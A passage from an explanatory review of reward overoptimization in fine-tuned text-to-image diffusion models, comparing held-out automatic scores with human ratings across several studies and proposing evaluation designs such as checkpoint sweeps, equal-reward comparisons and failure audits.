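Mao and colleagues provide better evidence on quality because their experts saw only two images at a time, so votes could not split. The experts compared the base Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned on text recognition by Flow-GRPO, and the tuned model did worse on both aesthetics and quality. Since quality also fell in this pairwise test, with a different generator and different raters, the loss of quality that Wang and colleagues found is unlikely to come from their four-way vote alone.

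### Whether 20 prompts are enough

The 420 votes on each question cover only 20 sets of images, with 21 votes per set. If votes on the same set have an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, and the 420 votes carry as much information as 60 independent ones. The table shows how this changes the margin of error for the base model's lead, which is the difference between the two models' vote shares.

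| Base model's lead over | Question | Lead, in points | 95% margin if votes are independent | 95% margin at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, early | Faithfulness | 9.8 | ±6.2 | ±16.5 |
| Flow-GRPO, early | Quality | 15.2 | ±6.7 | ±17.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, late | Faithfulness | 17.1 | ±5.5 | ±14.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, late | Quality | 25.0 | ±5.7 | ±15.0 |

The real correlation is unknown. The lead over the early checkpoint on faithfulness is significant only if the correlation is below about 0.07, which is low for several people looking at the same four pictures. For quality, the limit is about 0.21. The lead over the late checkpoint remains significant on both questions even at 0.3.

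The raters' votes are strong evidence of damage at the late checkpoint, but all three held-out scores also showed it. The alignment score disagreed with the raters only at the early checkpoint, where the votes could be due to chance. This considerably weakens the case that held-out scores missed damage the raters saw.

### Whether the score and the raters answered the same question

Even if the gap is real, the alignment score may have measured something different from what the raters judged. When a prompt asks for specific words in the image, better lettering improves the match between image and prompt. Wang and colleagues say the score first rose because the text became more accurate, then fell as other details disappeared from the pictures.

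The raters had already judged the lettering in a separate question, so they may have judged faithfulness mainly by the rest of the scene. For example, if a prompt asks for a vintage map with a title, and the picture shows a perfect title on a giant banner but no map, a single alignment score combines the gain from the lettering with the loss from the missing map. A rater who has just judged the lettering may count only the loss.

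The study by Mao and colleagues fits this explanation. They did not ask raters a separate question about lettering, and the text-tuned version of their model beat the base on faithfulness by a wide margin. But that version was also trained on similarity to a reference image, which may have protected the rest of the scene, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If this explanation is right, the missing scenery lowered UnifiedReward's score, but the better spelling raised it slightly more. A single vote would have hidden the trade-off in the TextNorm study in much the same way. A team could still be misled, because a slightly higher alignment score doesn't show that anything was lost.

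The same effect was stronger when Wang and colleagues trained on GenEval. UnifiedReward's alignment score rose from 3.297 for the base model to 3.436 at a GenEval reward of 0.85 and 3.446 at 0.89. By then the images were almost flat drawings with plain backgrounds, which can match these short prompts well if they show the requested objects. Coherence and style scores fell throughout. No panel voted on the GenEval images, so the evidence of damage is the researchers' inspection and those two scores.

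### A corrected score that still ranks the base model last

Wang and colleagues tried to build the warning into a single number. For text rendering, they averaged the three UnifiedReward scores into û and combined it with the text reward r:

corrected score = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

They subtracted 3 because the average mostly lies between 3 and 4, and added 0.2 only to make the curves easier to plot.

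| Model | Text reward | UnifiedReward average | Corrected score | Quality votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 | 33.10% |
| GDRO | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.570 | 33.81% |
| Flow-GRPO, early | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 | 17.86% |
| Flow-GRPO, late | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 | 8.09% |

The published formula gives 0.565 for GDRO, slightly less than the published 0.570, but the ranking stays the same.

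The corrected score ranks the tuned models in the same order as the quality votes. It also detected failures that the training reward did not. With a weaker penalty, GDRO reached a text reward of 0.85 within 100 steps, but the images had stripes across them and the corrected score fell quickly. In training on GenEval with the pairwise method DPO, the GenEval score kept rising while more and more images collapsed and the corrected score fell.

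The corrected score ranks the base model last, below even the late checkpoint, although raters picked the base model for quality four times as often as the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint's text reward is 1.63 times the base model's, and its û − 3 is 0.69 times the base model's. The gain in spelling therefore outweighs the loss of quality, and the product of the two terms is about 13% higher for the late checkpoint.

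That ranking could suit someone who mainly needs legible signs. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary constant. If the formula subtracted 3.1 instead of 3, the base model would score 0.390 and the late checkpoint 0.386, reversing their order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't measure the degree of reward hacking precisely. The score can help to choose a stopping point within a training run, but it can't show whether the chosen checkpoint is better than the base model.

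For GenEval, they left the alignment score out of the average because it rose as the images got worse. This was sensible, but someone first had to look at the images to work out which held-out score was misleading.

### An older disagreement, over ranking

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, report a different kind of disagreement. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on three reward models: the original HPS, PickScore and their own ImageReward. They used ReFL, which picks one of the later denoising steps at random and passes the reward's gradient back through that step. They scored the results with ImageReward, which was held out for the first two tuned models but was the training reward for the third. Annotators ranked images for the same prompts, and the win rates below are against the base model.

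| Model | Real user prompts: ImageReward | Real user prompts: win rate | Multi-task benchmark: ImageReward | Multi-task benchmark: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1058 | – | 0.1859 | – |
| Tuned on HPS | 0.4749 | 52.86% | 0.4646 | 52.86% |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.4618 | 56.91% | 0.4908 | 55.09% |
| Tuned on ImageReward | 0.6072 | 58.38% | 0.4822 | 58.67% |

On real user prompts, the model tuned on HPS had the higher held-out score, but the one tuned on PickScore had the higher win rate with raters. Both gaps are small. The scores differ by only 0.013, although each model gained more than 0.35 over the base, and the win rates differ by about four points.

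These results don't include the number of raters or prompts, but the win counts give a rough idea of how many comparisons there were. The base model won 399 comparisons against six methods: the three tuned models and three ways of choosing the best of 64 images. If raters compared it with each method equally often, there were about 180 comparisons without a tie per method. The margin of error on each win rate would then be at least seven points, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. On the multi-task benchmark, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, PickScore beat HPS both on the held-out score and with the raters.

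The disagreement is unlikely to come from asking people different questions, because the annotators seem to have followed the same ranking rules as the people whose choices trained ImageReward. Vote splitting isn't an issue either, since the annotators ranked the images and the win rates come from pairs. But this isn't evidence of damage that a score missed, because all three tuned models had a win rate above 50% against the base and a higher ImageReward score. The human win rates and ImageReward scores differ only on which of two apparent improvements is larger.

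The best-of-64 results show more clearly that when images are selected by a score, much of the further rise in that score may mean little to people. When Xu, Liu and colleagues chose images for real user prompts by PickScore, the average ImageReward score was 0.70 and the win rate over single base images was 72.2%. Choosing by ImageReward itself nearly doubled the score, to 1.34, but raised the win rate only to 73.3%.

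The same study also shows why researchers trust held-out scores. On 100 real user prompts, annotators ranked images from six generators, including DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. ImageReward put the six in the same order as the human votes. But these models differed widely, from 507 wins for the best to 74 for the worst, and the researchers hadn't tuned any of them on a reward for this test. A score that ranks such models correctly can still miss a smaller change in a model tuned on a related score.

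### Cases of agreement, and cases with a result missing

PickScore and human ratings agreed on the model that Mao and colleagues trained with their DINO reward. PickScore, which was not the training reward here, rose from 21.70 to 21.90, and people preferred the tuned model to the base on all three questions. The tuned model also did better on both measures than one trained directly on reference images by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model scored 21.60 on PickScore and lost more than 70% of comparisons with the DINO model on both aesthetics and quality.

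The size of the rise in PickScore is misleading here too. Training on PickScore itself raised the score by 1.08, but the model's win rate over the base on aesthetics was almost the same as after training with DINO. The PickScore-tuned model lost to the base on quality, but this can't count as damage that held-out scores missed, because Mao and colleagues report no held-out score for that model, and one might have caught the damage.

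A similar gap affects the clearest human record of gradual damage in the *ImageReward* study. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested RAFT, a competing method that repeatedly generates images, keeps the ones with the highest reward and trains on them. In each round, the program generated ten images for each of 10,000 prompts and kept 10,000 of the 100,000. People ranked the results for 466 real user prompts and 90 prompts from the multi-task benchmark:

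| RAFT rounds | Win rate over the base, real user prompts | Win rate over the base, multi-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.86% | 42.31% |
| 2 | 30.85% | 33.02% |
| 3 | 20.97% | 26.19% |

After one round, raters found the model about as good as the base on real user prompts. After three, they preferred the base almost four times out of five. The decline is too large and steady to be chance. The raters may have had an interest in the result, because the study describes this evaluation as consistent with an earlier one in which its authors did the ranking, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain why each round looked so much worse than the last. The comparison includes no automatic scores for the three versions, so it is unclear whether a held-out score would have revealed a problem after the first round or only after the third.

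The experiments by He and colleagues, by contrast, included many held-out scores but no human votes. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and scored four images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts. One of the algorithms they used was DiffusionNFT, which adjusts the generator's predictions directly and does not need the probability of each denoising step.

| Model | GenEval (training reward) | CLIPScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
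|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 28.2 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 |
| GRPO, no penalty, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 28.4 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 4.80 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 28.8 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 4.23 |
| DiffusionNFT, with penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 29.0 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 4.55 |

CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was higher than the base model's in all three runs. In the two runs without a penalty, the other four held-out scores all fell, some by a lot, so a team that checked only CLIPScore would have missed the problem. Similarly, in the GenEval result with UnifiedReward, alignment rose while coherence and style fell.

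In the last run, the tuned model scored higher than the base on three held-out metrics (CLIPScore, ImageReward and HPSv3) but lower on two others (PickScore and the aesthetic score). The distance between images for the same prompt also fell from 21.8 to 13.7. Without human votes, there is no good way to tell which scores to trust, and AI judges might disagree as well.

### How much the cases support

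Setting aside the cases in which a result is missing leaves these comparisons between held-out scores and human votes:

| Case | Held-out score | Human votes | Do they agree? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, early Flow-GRPO checkpoint | Alignment rose by 0.031 | Fewer faithfulness votes than the base | No | Split votes, 20 prompts, and a score that includes the lettering |
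| Same checkpoint | Style fell by 0.081 | Fewer quality votes than the base | Yes | Split votes and 20 prompts |
| Late Flow-GRPO checkpoint | Alignment, coherence and style fell | Far fewer votes than the base on both questions | Yes | 20 prompts |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues, real user prompts | HPS tuning ahead of PickScore tuning by 0.013 | PickScore tuning ahead by four points | No, on ranking only | Both gaps are very small |
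| Same models, multi-task benchmark | PickScore tuning ahead by 0.026 | PickScore tuning ahead by two points | Yes | Both gaps are very small |
| Mao and colleagues, DINO reward | PickScore rose by 0.20 | Better than the base on all three questions | Yes | Unclear number of judgments |

The first row is the only case in which a held-out score rose while raters found damage, and there are three plausible explanations besides a failure of the score. In that study, two other scores from the same program agreed with the raters. None of the cases shows every reported held-out score rising while raters clearly preferred the base model.

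The evidence supports only the fairly narrow claim that a single held-out score can miss a loss that people see. The risk seems greatest when the score measures how well images match the prompt and the training reward improves part of that match. Scores for how images look often fell in these experiments, at least when the training reward was a rule about text or objects. It is much less clear whether they would also fall after training on a preference model, which shares more of their errors. In theory, a miss is most likely in that case, and the quality votes against the PickScore-tuned model would have been a good test if the study had included a held-out score.

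These cases also can't show how often held-out scores fail. Wang et al. and Mao et al. proposed methods to reduce reward hacking, so they had reason to look for rival checkpoints with visible damage. A team that finds no disagreement between its scores and its raters has less reason to report it.

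## Study designs that expose overoptimization

Most doubts about the cases in the previous section come from the study designs. Raters often saw only one checkpoint per method, or no one had computed a held-out score for the model they rated. Five designs can address these problems. All build on the side-by-side comparison with the base model but differ in which images they show raters.

### Rating several checkpoints

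A checkpoint sweep compares several checkpoints from one fine-tuning run with the base model. Researchers generate images from each model with the same prompts and seeds, and human raters compare each checkpoint's images with the base model's. The researchers then plot each checkpoint's win rate alongside its training reward and at least one held-out reward. Overoptimization begins where the win rate starts to fall while the training reward is still rising.

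A single comparison can't locate that point. *Z-Reward* (2026) rightly uses the same held-out prompts for its reward curves and its blind human comparison, in which people on balance preferred the tuned model. But that result doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was even better. The RAFT votes described earlier covered several stages of training, but without automatic scores.

Ban and colleagues tested versions of FLUX.2-dev tuned only on their Arena reward model or only on PickScore, at training steps 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150. They report that the reward kept rising while "actual quality" levelled off and then fell. They measured this quality with an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rather than human raters. The public voters on the Arena site saw only models trained on a combination of rewards.

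In Gemini's evaluations, the Arena version at best roughly matched the base model, and the PickScore version did worse than the base model at every checkpoint. Both versions lost to the base model on faithfulness by a margin that grew during training, while the Arena version matched or beat it on aesthetics. Ban and colleagues conclude that training sacrificed requested content for visual appeal.

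That is plausible, but Gemini judged aesthetics using a criterion that also covers realism, coherence and artifacts, so the curve can't show whether the images became prettier, more broken or both. GPT-5.4 ranked the two versions in the opposite order, so human raters might put the turning point at a different step or find none.

A sweep should include a checkpoint from soon after training begins. The PickScore model was already behind at step 30, the first checkpoint tested, so any peak must have come earlier. With other methods, damage can take much longer to appear. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that image quality collapsed around step 160 of training on HPSv2, with severe oversaturation, while the score kept rising. Spacing checkpoints evenly by training reward is usually better than spacing them by step.

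Automatic scores can help determine which checkpoints people should rate. Hong and colleagues tracked several scores over about 3,000 steps, and PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore did not rise consistently under any training reward. If a held-out score stalls while the training reward rises, that is a good reason to add human ratings at that stage. Late checkpoints need human ratings even if both scores keep rising.

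A study should plot scores against training steps, because a model that improves quickly and then collapses could have the same average score as one that stays level. *DiT-Reward* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to score 18 checkpoints between steps 60 and 1,080. Training on its own reward instead of HPSv3 raised the average overall score from 7.18 to 7.41 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 6.61 to 7.02 with Gemini. Those averages favour the new reward, but they don't show whether quality fell late in training.

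A sweep needs a separate set of human ratings for each checkpoint, but the base images only have to be generated once. Varying the penalty for moving away from the base model, instead of the number of steps, takes far more compute because each setting needs its own training run. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tuned the generator SDXL at six penalty strengths between 500 and 10,000. Each run took about 336 GPU hours, for a total of roughly 2,000. The weakest penalty produced visibly damaged images and scored lower on PickScore, HPS and CLIP than a strength of 2,000.

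They also propose a cheaper way to explore such settings. At each denoising step, the program runs both the base model and the tuned model and mixes their predictions. When the two have the same variance, the mixed mean is

μ = (1 − λ) μ_base + λ μ_tuned.

This mixture approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ, where β is the penalty actually used in training. With λ = 0.25, a model trained at β = 500 can be used to approximate one trained at β = 2,000. A team could use such mixtures to find promising settings before paying for ratings. But Manujith and colleagues warn that the images can differ visibly even when the scores match, so raters should see images from the model the team plans to release.

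A sweep over optimization strength can still miss overoptimization. If the reward gives high scores to glossy pictures and raters also prefer them, the fine-tuned model's win rate may never fall as optimization increases. Raters also can't notice that a model's images resemble each other if they see only one image from each model.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

A method can appear to cause less damage simply because it has optimized the reward less. An equal-reward comparison removes this advantage by comparing checkpoints from each method that have reached the same training reward.

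Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, used this design with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their method adds a second term to the reward so that the generated images as a group stay varied and close to the base model's. In the main version, the extra reward for an image is

average distance to the tuned model's other images − average distance to the base model's images.

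One study added a two-part term to RAM, an existing reinforcement-learning method, to discourage repetition and drift. It trained a model three times in each setting and, from each run, selected the first checkpoint that reached a set reward, such as 0.95 on GenEval.

They then generated 64 images per prompt. Drift was the Fréchet distance between these and 64 images from the base model. Diversity was 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. These are some of the results on the GenEval test prompts:

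| Model | GenEval reward | Drift (lower is closer to the base) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | – | 0.302 |
| AWM | 0.95 | 158.9 | 0.095 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 144.4 | 0.109 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 114.3 | 0.155 |
| RAM, with a stronger penalty | 0.95 | 113.2 | 0.184 |
| RAM with the extra reward | 0.95 | 111.2 | 0.200 |

Models with the same reward kept between 31% and 66% of the base model's diversity. Passaro and colleagues report PickScore and ImageReward but don't use them to measure reward hacking, because these scores rate each image alone and can't show when a model makes nearly the same picture every time.

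Human ratings would help to interpret these measures. A model that rises from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval has to drift from its base, and some of that drift is the intended improvement. People could judge whether the rest makes the images look worse, and whether a difference in diversity between 0.184 and 0.200 is visible. They could also check whether the models are equally good at the trained skill. Two models with the same text reward may differ in legibility if one has learned to draw letters that suit the recognition software rather than human readers.

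The natural way to run this comparison with human raters is to show them the two matched checkpoints and the base model in pairs, and to ask separately about the trained skill and image quality. The GDRO votes described earlier included one such matched pair, GDRO and the early Flow-GRPO checkpoint.

Models can be hard to match on reward. One method in the study, RSM, jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between saved checkpoints, so it had to be tested at 0.94. The first checkpoint above a threshold may also have crossed it partly by luck, so the team should measure its reward again on new images before anyone rates them.

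The threshold also excludes models that never reach it. RAM with the strongest penalty reached only 0.94 and was therefore excluded, although people might have preferred its images. Testing at two or three reward levels makes the result less dependent on one threshold.

### Showing sets of images

Suppose a base model draws half its lighthouses at sunset and the tuned model draws all of them that way. A rater who sees one image from each has no reason to suspect that the tuned model's images lack variety. A rater who sees eight from each would see eight sunsets from the tuned model and about four from the base model, which would produce eight by chance only once in 256 sets.

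Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, collected human judgments of sets of images, though not for reward-tuned models. Annotators saw two grids of eight images and imagined that two designers had made them as sketches for a project presentation. They rated which designer's sketches they would rather show their group, on a five-point scale with a midpoint for no difference. Three annotators judged each pair of sets, so comparing three generators on 1,500 prompts took 13,500 judgments.

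A judgment took 106 seconds and cost about $0.50 on average. At that rate, 200 prompts with three raters each would take about 18 hours and cost $300 per comparison. Fleiss' kappa, another agreement measure that corrects for chance, was moderate on prompts taken from image captions (0.57 and 0.58) but only 0.33 on prompts from real users. The lower agreement is a concern because real users' prompts usually matter most.

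People don't simply prefer the more varied set of images. Arabzadeh and colleagues calculated a simple diversity score from the average similarity between a set's images, so a set could score as diverse because half its images didn't match the prompt. On prompts where all three annotators agreed, the score matched their choice only 42% to 53% of the time, depending on the generators and prompts.

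Scores that combined relevance with a penalty for repetition agreed with annotators more often. On real users' prompts, adding the penalty to one relevance score raised agreement from 57.7% to 59.3% for one pair of generators and from 61.5% to 63.1% for another. These gains are small, so they are only weak evidence that annotators cared about repetition.

A team looking for repetition should ask raters "Which set contains more distinct pictures that fit the description?" rather than "Which set do you prefer?" The prompts should leave room for variety, since eight similar pictures are a correct response to a detailed request for one exact scene. The software should also shuffle the positions of the pictures within each grid.

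Even eight images from one prompt are too few to reveal some changes. If tuning lowers the share of portraits that show an older person from 20% to 5%, 17% of the base model's eight-image sets will show no older people, and 34% of the tuned model's sets will show at least one. To detect such changes, raters can count the feature in each set, and the team can add up the counts over many prompts. Malformed hands are harder to find in sets, because each image is small and one fault among eight is easy to overlook.

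### Choosing images by their scores

When two scores disagree about which of two images is better, at least one score is wrong, unless the images are equally good. Human votes on such pairs can show which score to trust.

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, compared two reward models. One learned directly from people's overall ratings, while the other first predicted 12 attributes, such as distortion and brightness, and then combined them. The researchers scored newly generated images with both models and selected 194 pairs on which the models substantially disagreed. Three people judged each pair and could answer "unsure".

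Of the 582 votes, 25.6% went to the first reward model's choice, 24.9% went to the second's, and 49.5% were "unsure". Large disagreements between scores may therefore concern differences people hardly care about. When asked which image was more distorted, raters were unsure only 31.3% of the time, so they could often see a difference in distortion without having an overall preference.

The overall votes took an average of 52.7 seconds each, or about nine hours in total, and scoring extra images with software costs little. The study did not fine-tune a generator, but its method is easy to adapt. A team can generate one image from the tuned model and one from the base model for each of 1,000 prompts, score them all with the training reward and a held-out reward, and send raters the pairs that the two rewards rank differently.

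The disagreements leave out errors that both scores share. These invented results show the problem:

| Which image scores higher? | Pairs | People prefer the tuned image |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned image on both scores | 700 | 45% |
| Tuned image on the training reward, base image on the held-out reward | 200 | 50% |
| Base image on the training reward | 100 | 20% |

In the 700 pairs where both scores favour the tuned image, people usually prefer the base image, so both scores are rewarding something people dislike. A study of only the 200 pairs where the scores disagree would miss this, because in those pairs people prefer each model's images equally often.

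Raters should therefore also compare base images with tuned images that rank high on both scores, such as those in the top 5% on each. If the scores are right, people should prefer the tuned images by a wide margin. If they don't, the scores probably share an error, and its cause may be easy to see in such extreme examples.

Votes on selected pairs don't give the overall win rate. The overall rate in the example is 43.5% (0.7 × 45% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%), but a team that rated 100 pairs from each row and took a plain average would get 38.3%. Weighting each row by its share of the 1,000 pairs corrects this, but only if the team drew pairs at random within every row. No weighting can recover the overall rate from the disagreements alone, or from the top 5%. The simplest solution is to rate a separate random sample and analyze its results separately.

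### Auditing the losses

A failure audit can reveal faults the team had not thought to ask about, whereas the earlier designs start with a question the team already has. People look through the fine-tuned model's images that lost to the base model's and describe what went wrong.

Ban and colleagues audited 205 failures. These were probably the pairs Gemini had judged to be losses, since the early version of FLUX.2-dev had 204 clear losses on the validation prompts. The team found two faults, garbled text and drift toward photographs, and each led to a different kind of detector question.

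Garbled text is visible in a single image, so the detector checked each image separately for misspelt or meaningless lettering. Drift is a change from the base model, and it is hard to tell from one picture whether a storybook scene looks too photographic. The detector therefore compared the tuned and base models' images for the same prompt and identified the more photorealistic one, but only for prompts where a photographic style would be wrong. Human raters can likewise mark lettering errors one image at a time and judge drift side by side.

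A second training run with these detectors had 234 clear losses, of which 92 were shared with the first version and 142 were new. Another 112 of the first version's losses disappeared. Some of this change would occur between any two training runs. According to Gemini, clean text accounted for 9% of the second version's wins, up from 3%, but the overall win rate fell slightly, from 64.2% to 63.5%. The named fault may well have become rarer without the model improving overall. A team should therefore repeat the audit after each change.

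At two minutes per pair, one person can audit 205 losses in about seven hours. If a fault appears in 2% of losses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 98% with 205 cases but only 64% with 50. Recognizing a pattern takes more than one example, so the auditor may still miss rare faults.

Inspecting only the fine-tuned model's losing images can't show how common a fault is or whether fine-tuning caused it. Suppose garbled text appears in 60 of 200 losing images and in 80 of the other 800. The overall rate is 14%, and most of the affected images did not lose. If the base model's rate is 10%, fine-tuning added only four percentage points. Auditors should also inspect randomly chosen winning images and base-model images, without knowing which model made each one. Once they have defined the faults, other raters should count them in images generated from new prompts.

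If an AI judge chose the losses, the audit may also miss flaws that the judge can't detect. Adding some pairs that people judged to be losses reduces this risk.

### A worked checkpoint study

In this hypothetical study, a team fine-tunes an image generator on one preference model and holds out another. It compares five checkpoints with the base model on 200 prompts, and three people judge each pair, for a total of 5 × 200 × 3 = 3,000 judgments per question. At 30 seconds per judgment and $12 an hour, each question takes 25 hours of rater time and costs $300. The team asks three questions and counts ties as half a win.

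| Step | Training reward | Held-out reward | Overall win rate | Aesthetic quality | Prompt faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 56% | 58% | 51% |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 61% | 66% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 51% | 67% | 41% |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 43% | 61% | 36% |

Both rewards rise at every checkpoint, so the team would release the last one if it looked only at the scores. But people like the model best at step 200 and prefer the base model by step 500. Their answers to the detailed questions suggest this is because the images lose more and more of the requested content, even though they still look better than the base model's at step 500.

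With three ratings on each of 200 prompts and the intra-cluster correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the 95% margin of error for each win rate is about 5.1 points. The 95% interval for the overall win rate at step 500 is about 38% to 48%, which is entirely below 50%. At step 200 it is about 56% to 66%. Both results remain significant after Holm's correction for the five overall comparisons.

The exact peak is less certain and could be anywhere from step 100 to step 300. All checkpoints share the same prompts, so the margin of error for the difference between two of them depends on how closely their results for each prompt are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the margin is again about 5.1 points. The ten-point fall from step 200 to step 400 exceeds this margin, but the gaps of five and three points between step 200 and its neighbours do not. A study of this size would detect a real five-point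 fall in preference between two checkpoints only about half the time.

The team can't yet conclude that the step 200 checkpoint is undamaged either. Its faithfulness win rate is 50%, with an interval from 44.9% to 55.1%, so the team can't quite rule out a five-point loss. Because the team chose this checkpoint as the best of five, its measured overall win rate is also probably a little too high.

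The next step is to compare step 200 with the base model on about 420 new prompts, again with three ratings each. If the two models are equally faithful, this test has an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss. Meanwhile, the team can audit the losses at step 500, where the faults should be most obvious, and use the findings to write more specific questions for the new test. Raters saw only one pair at a time, so the team should also show them sets of images for some of the open prompts before deciding that step 200 is safe to release.

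### Matching the design to the damage

The best design depends on what kind of damage the team suspects:

| Suspected damage | Most suitable design | What raters judge | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality that improves and then falls | Checkpoint sweep | Overall preference over the base model at each stage | A peak between checkpoints, or a bias that raters share with the reward |
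| Gradual loss of requested content | Checkpoint sweep with a faithfulness question | How much of the prompt each image shows | Content that the test prompts never request |
| Side effects that differ between training methods | Equal-reward comparison | Image quality and the trained skill, with the base model included | Better images at a reward below the threshold |
| Repeated compositions or drift toward one style | Image sets | How many different, suitable pictures each set contains | Small faults in single images |
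| Faults that both automatic scores reward | Selection by score, including images rated highly by both | Tuned images against base images | How common the fault is, unless raters also see a random sample |
| Faults nobody expected | Failure audit | What went wrong in each loss, then how often it occurs on new prompts | Faults in images that won, unless auditors inspect those too |
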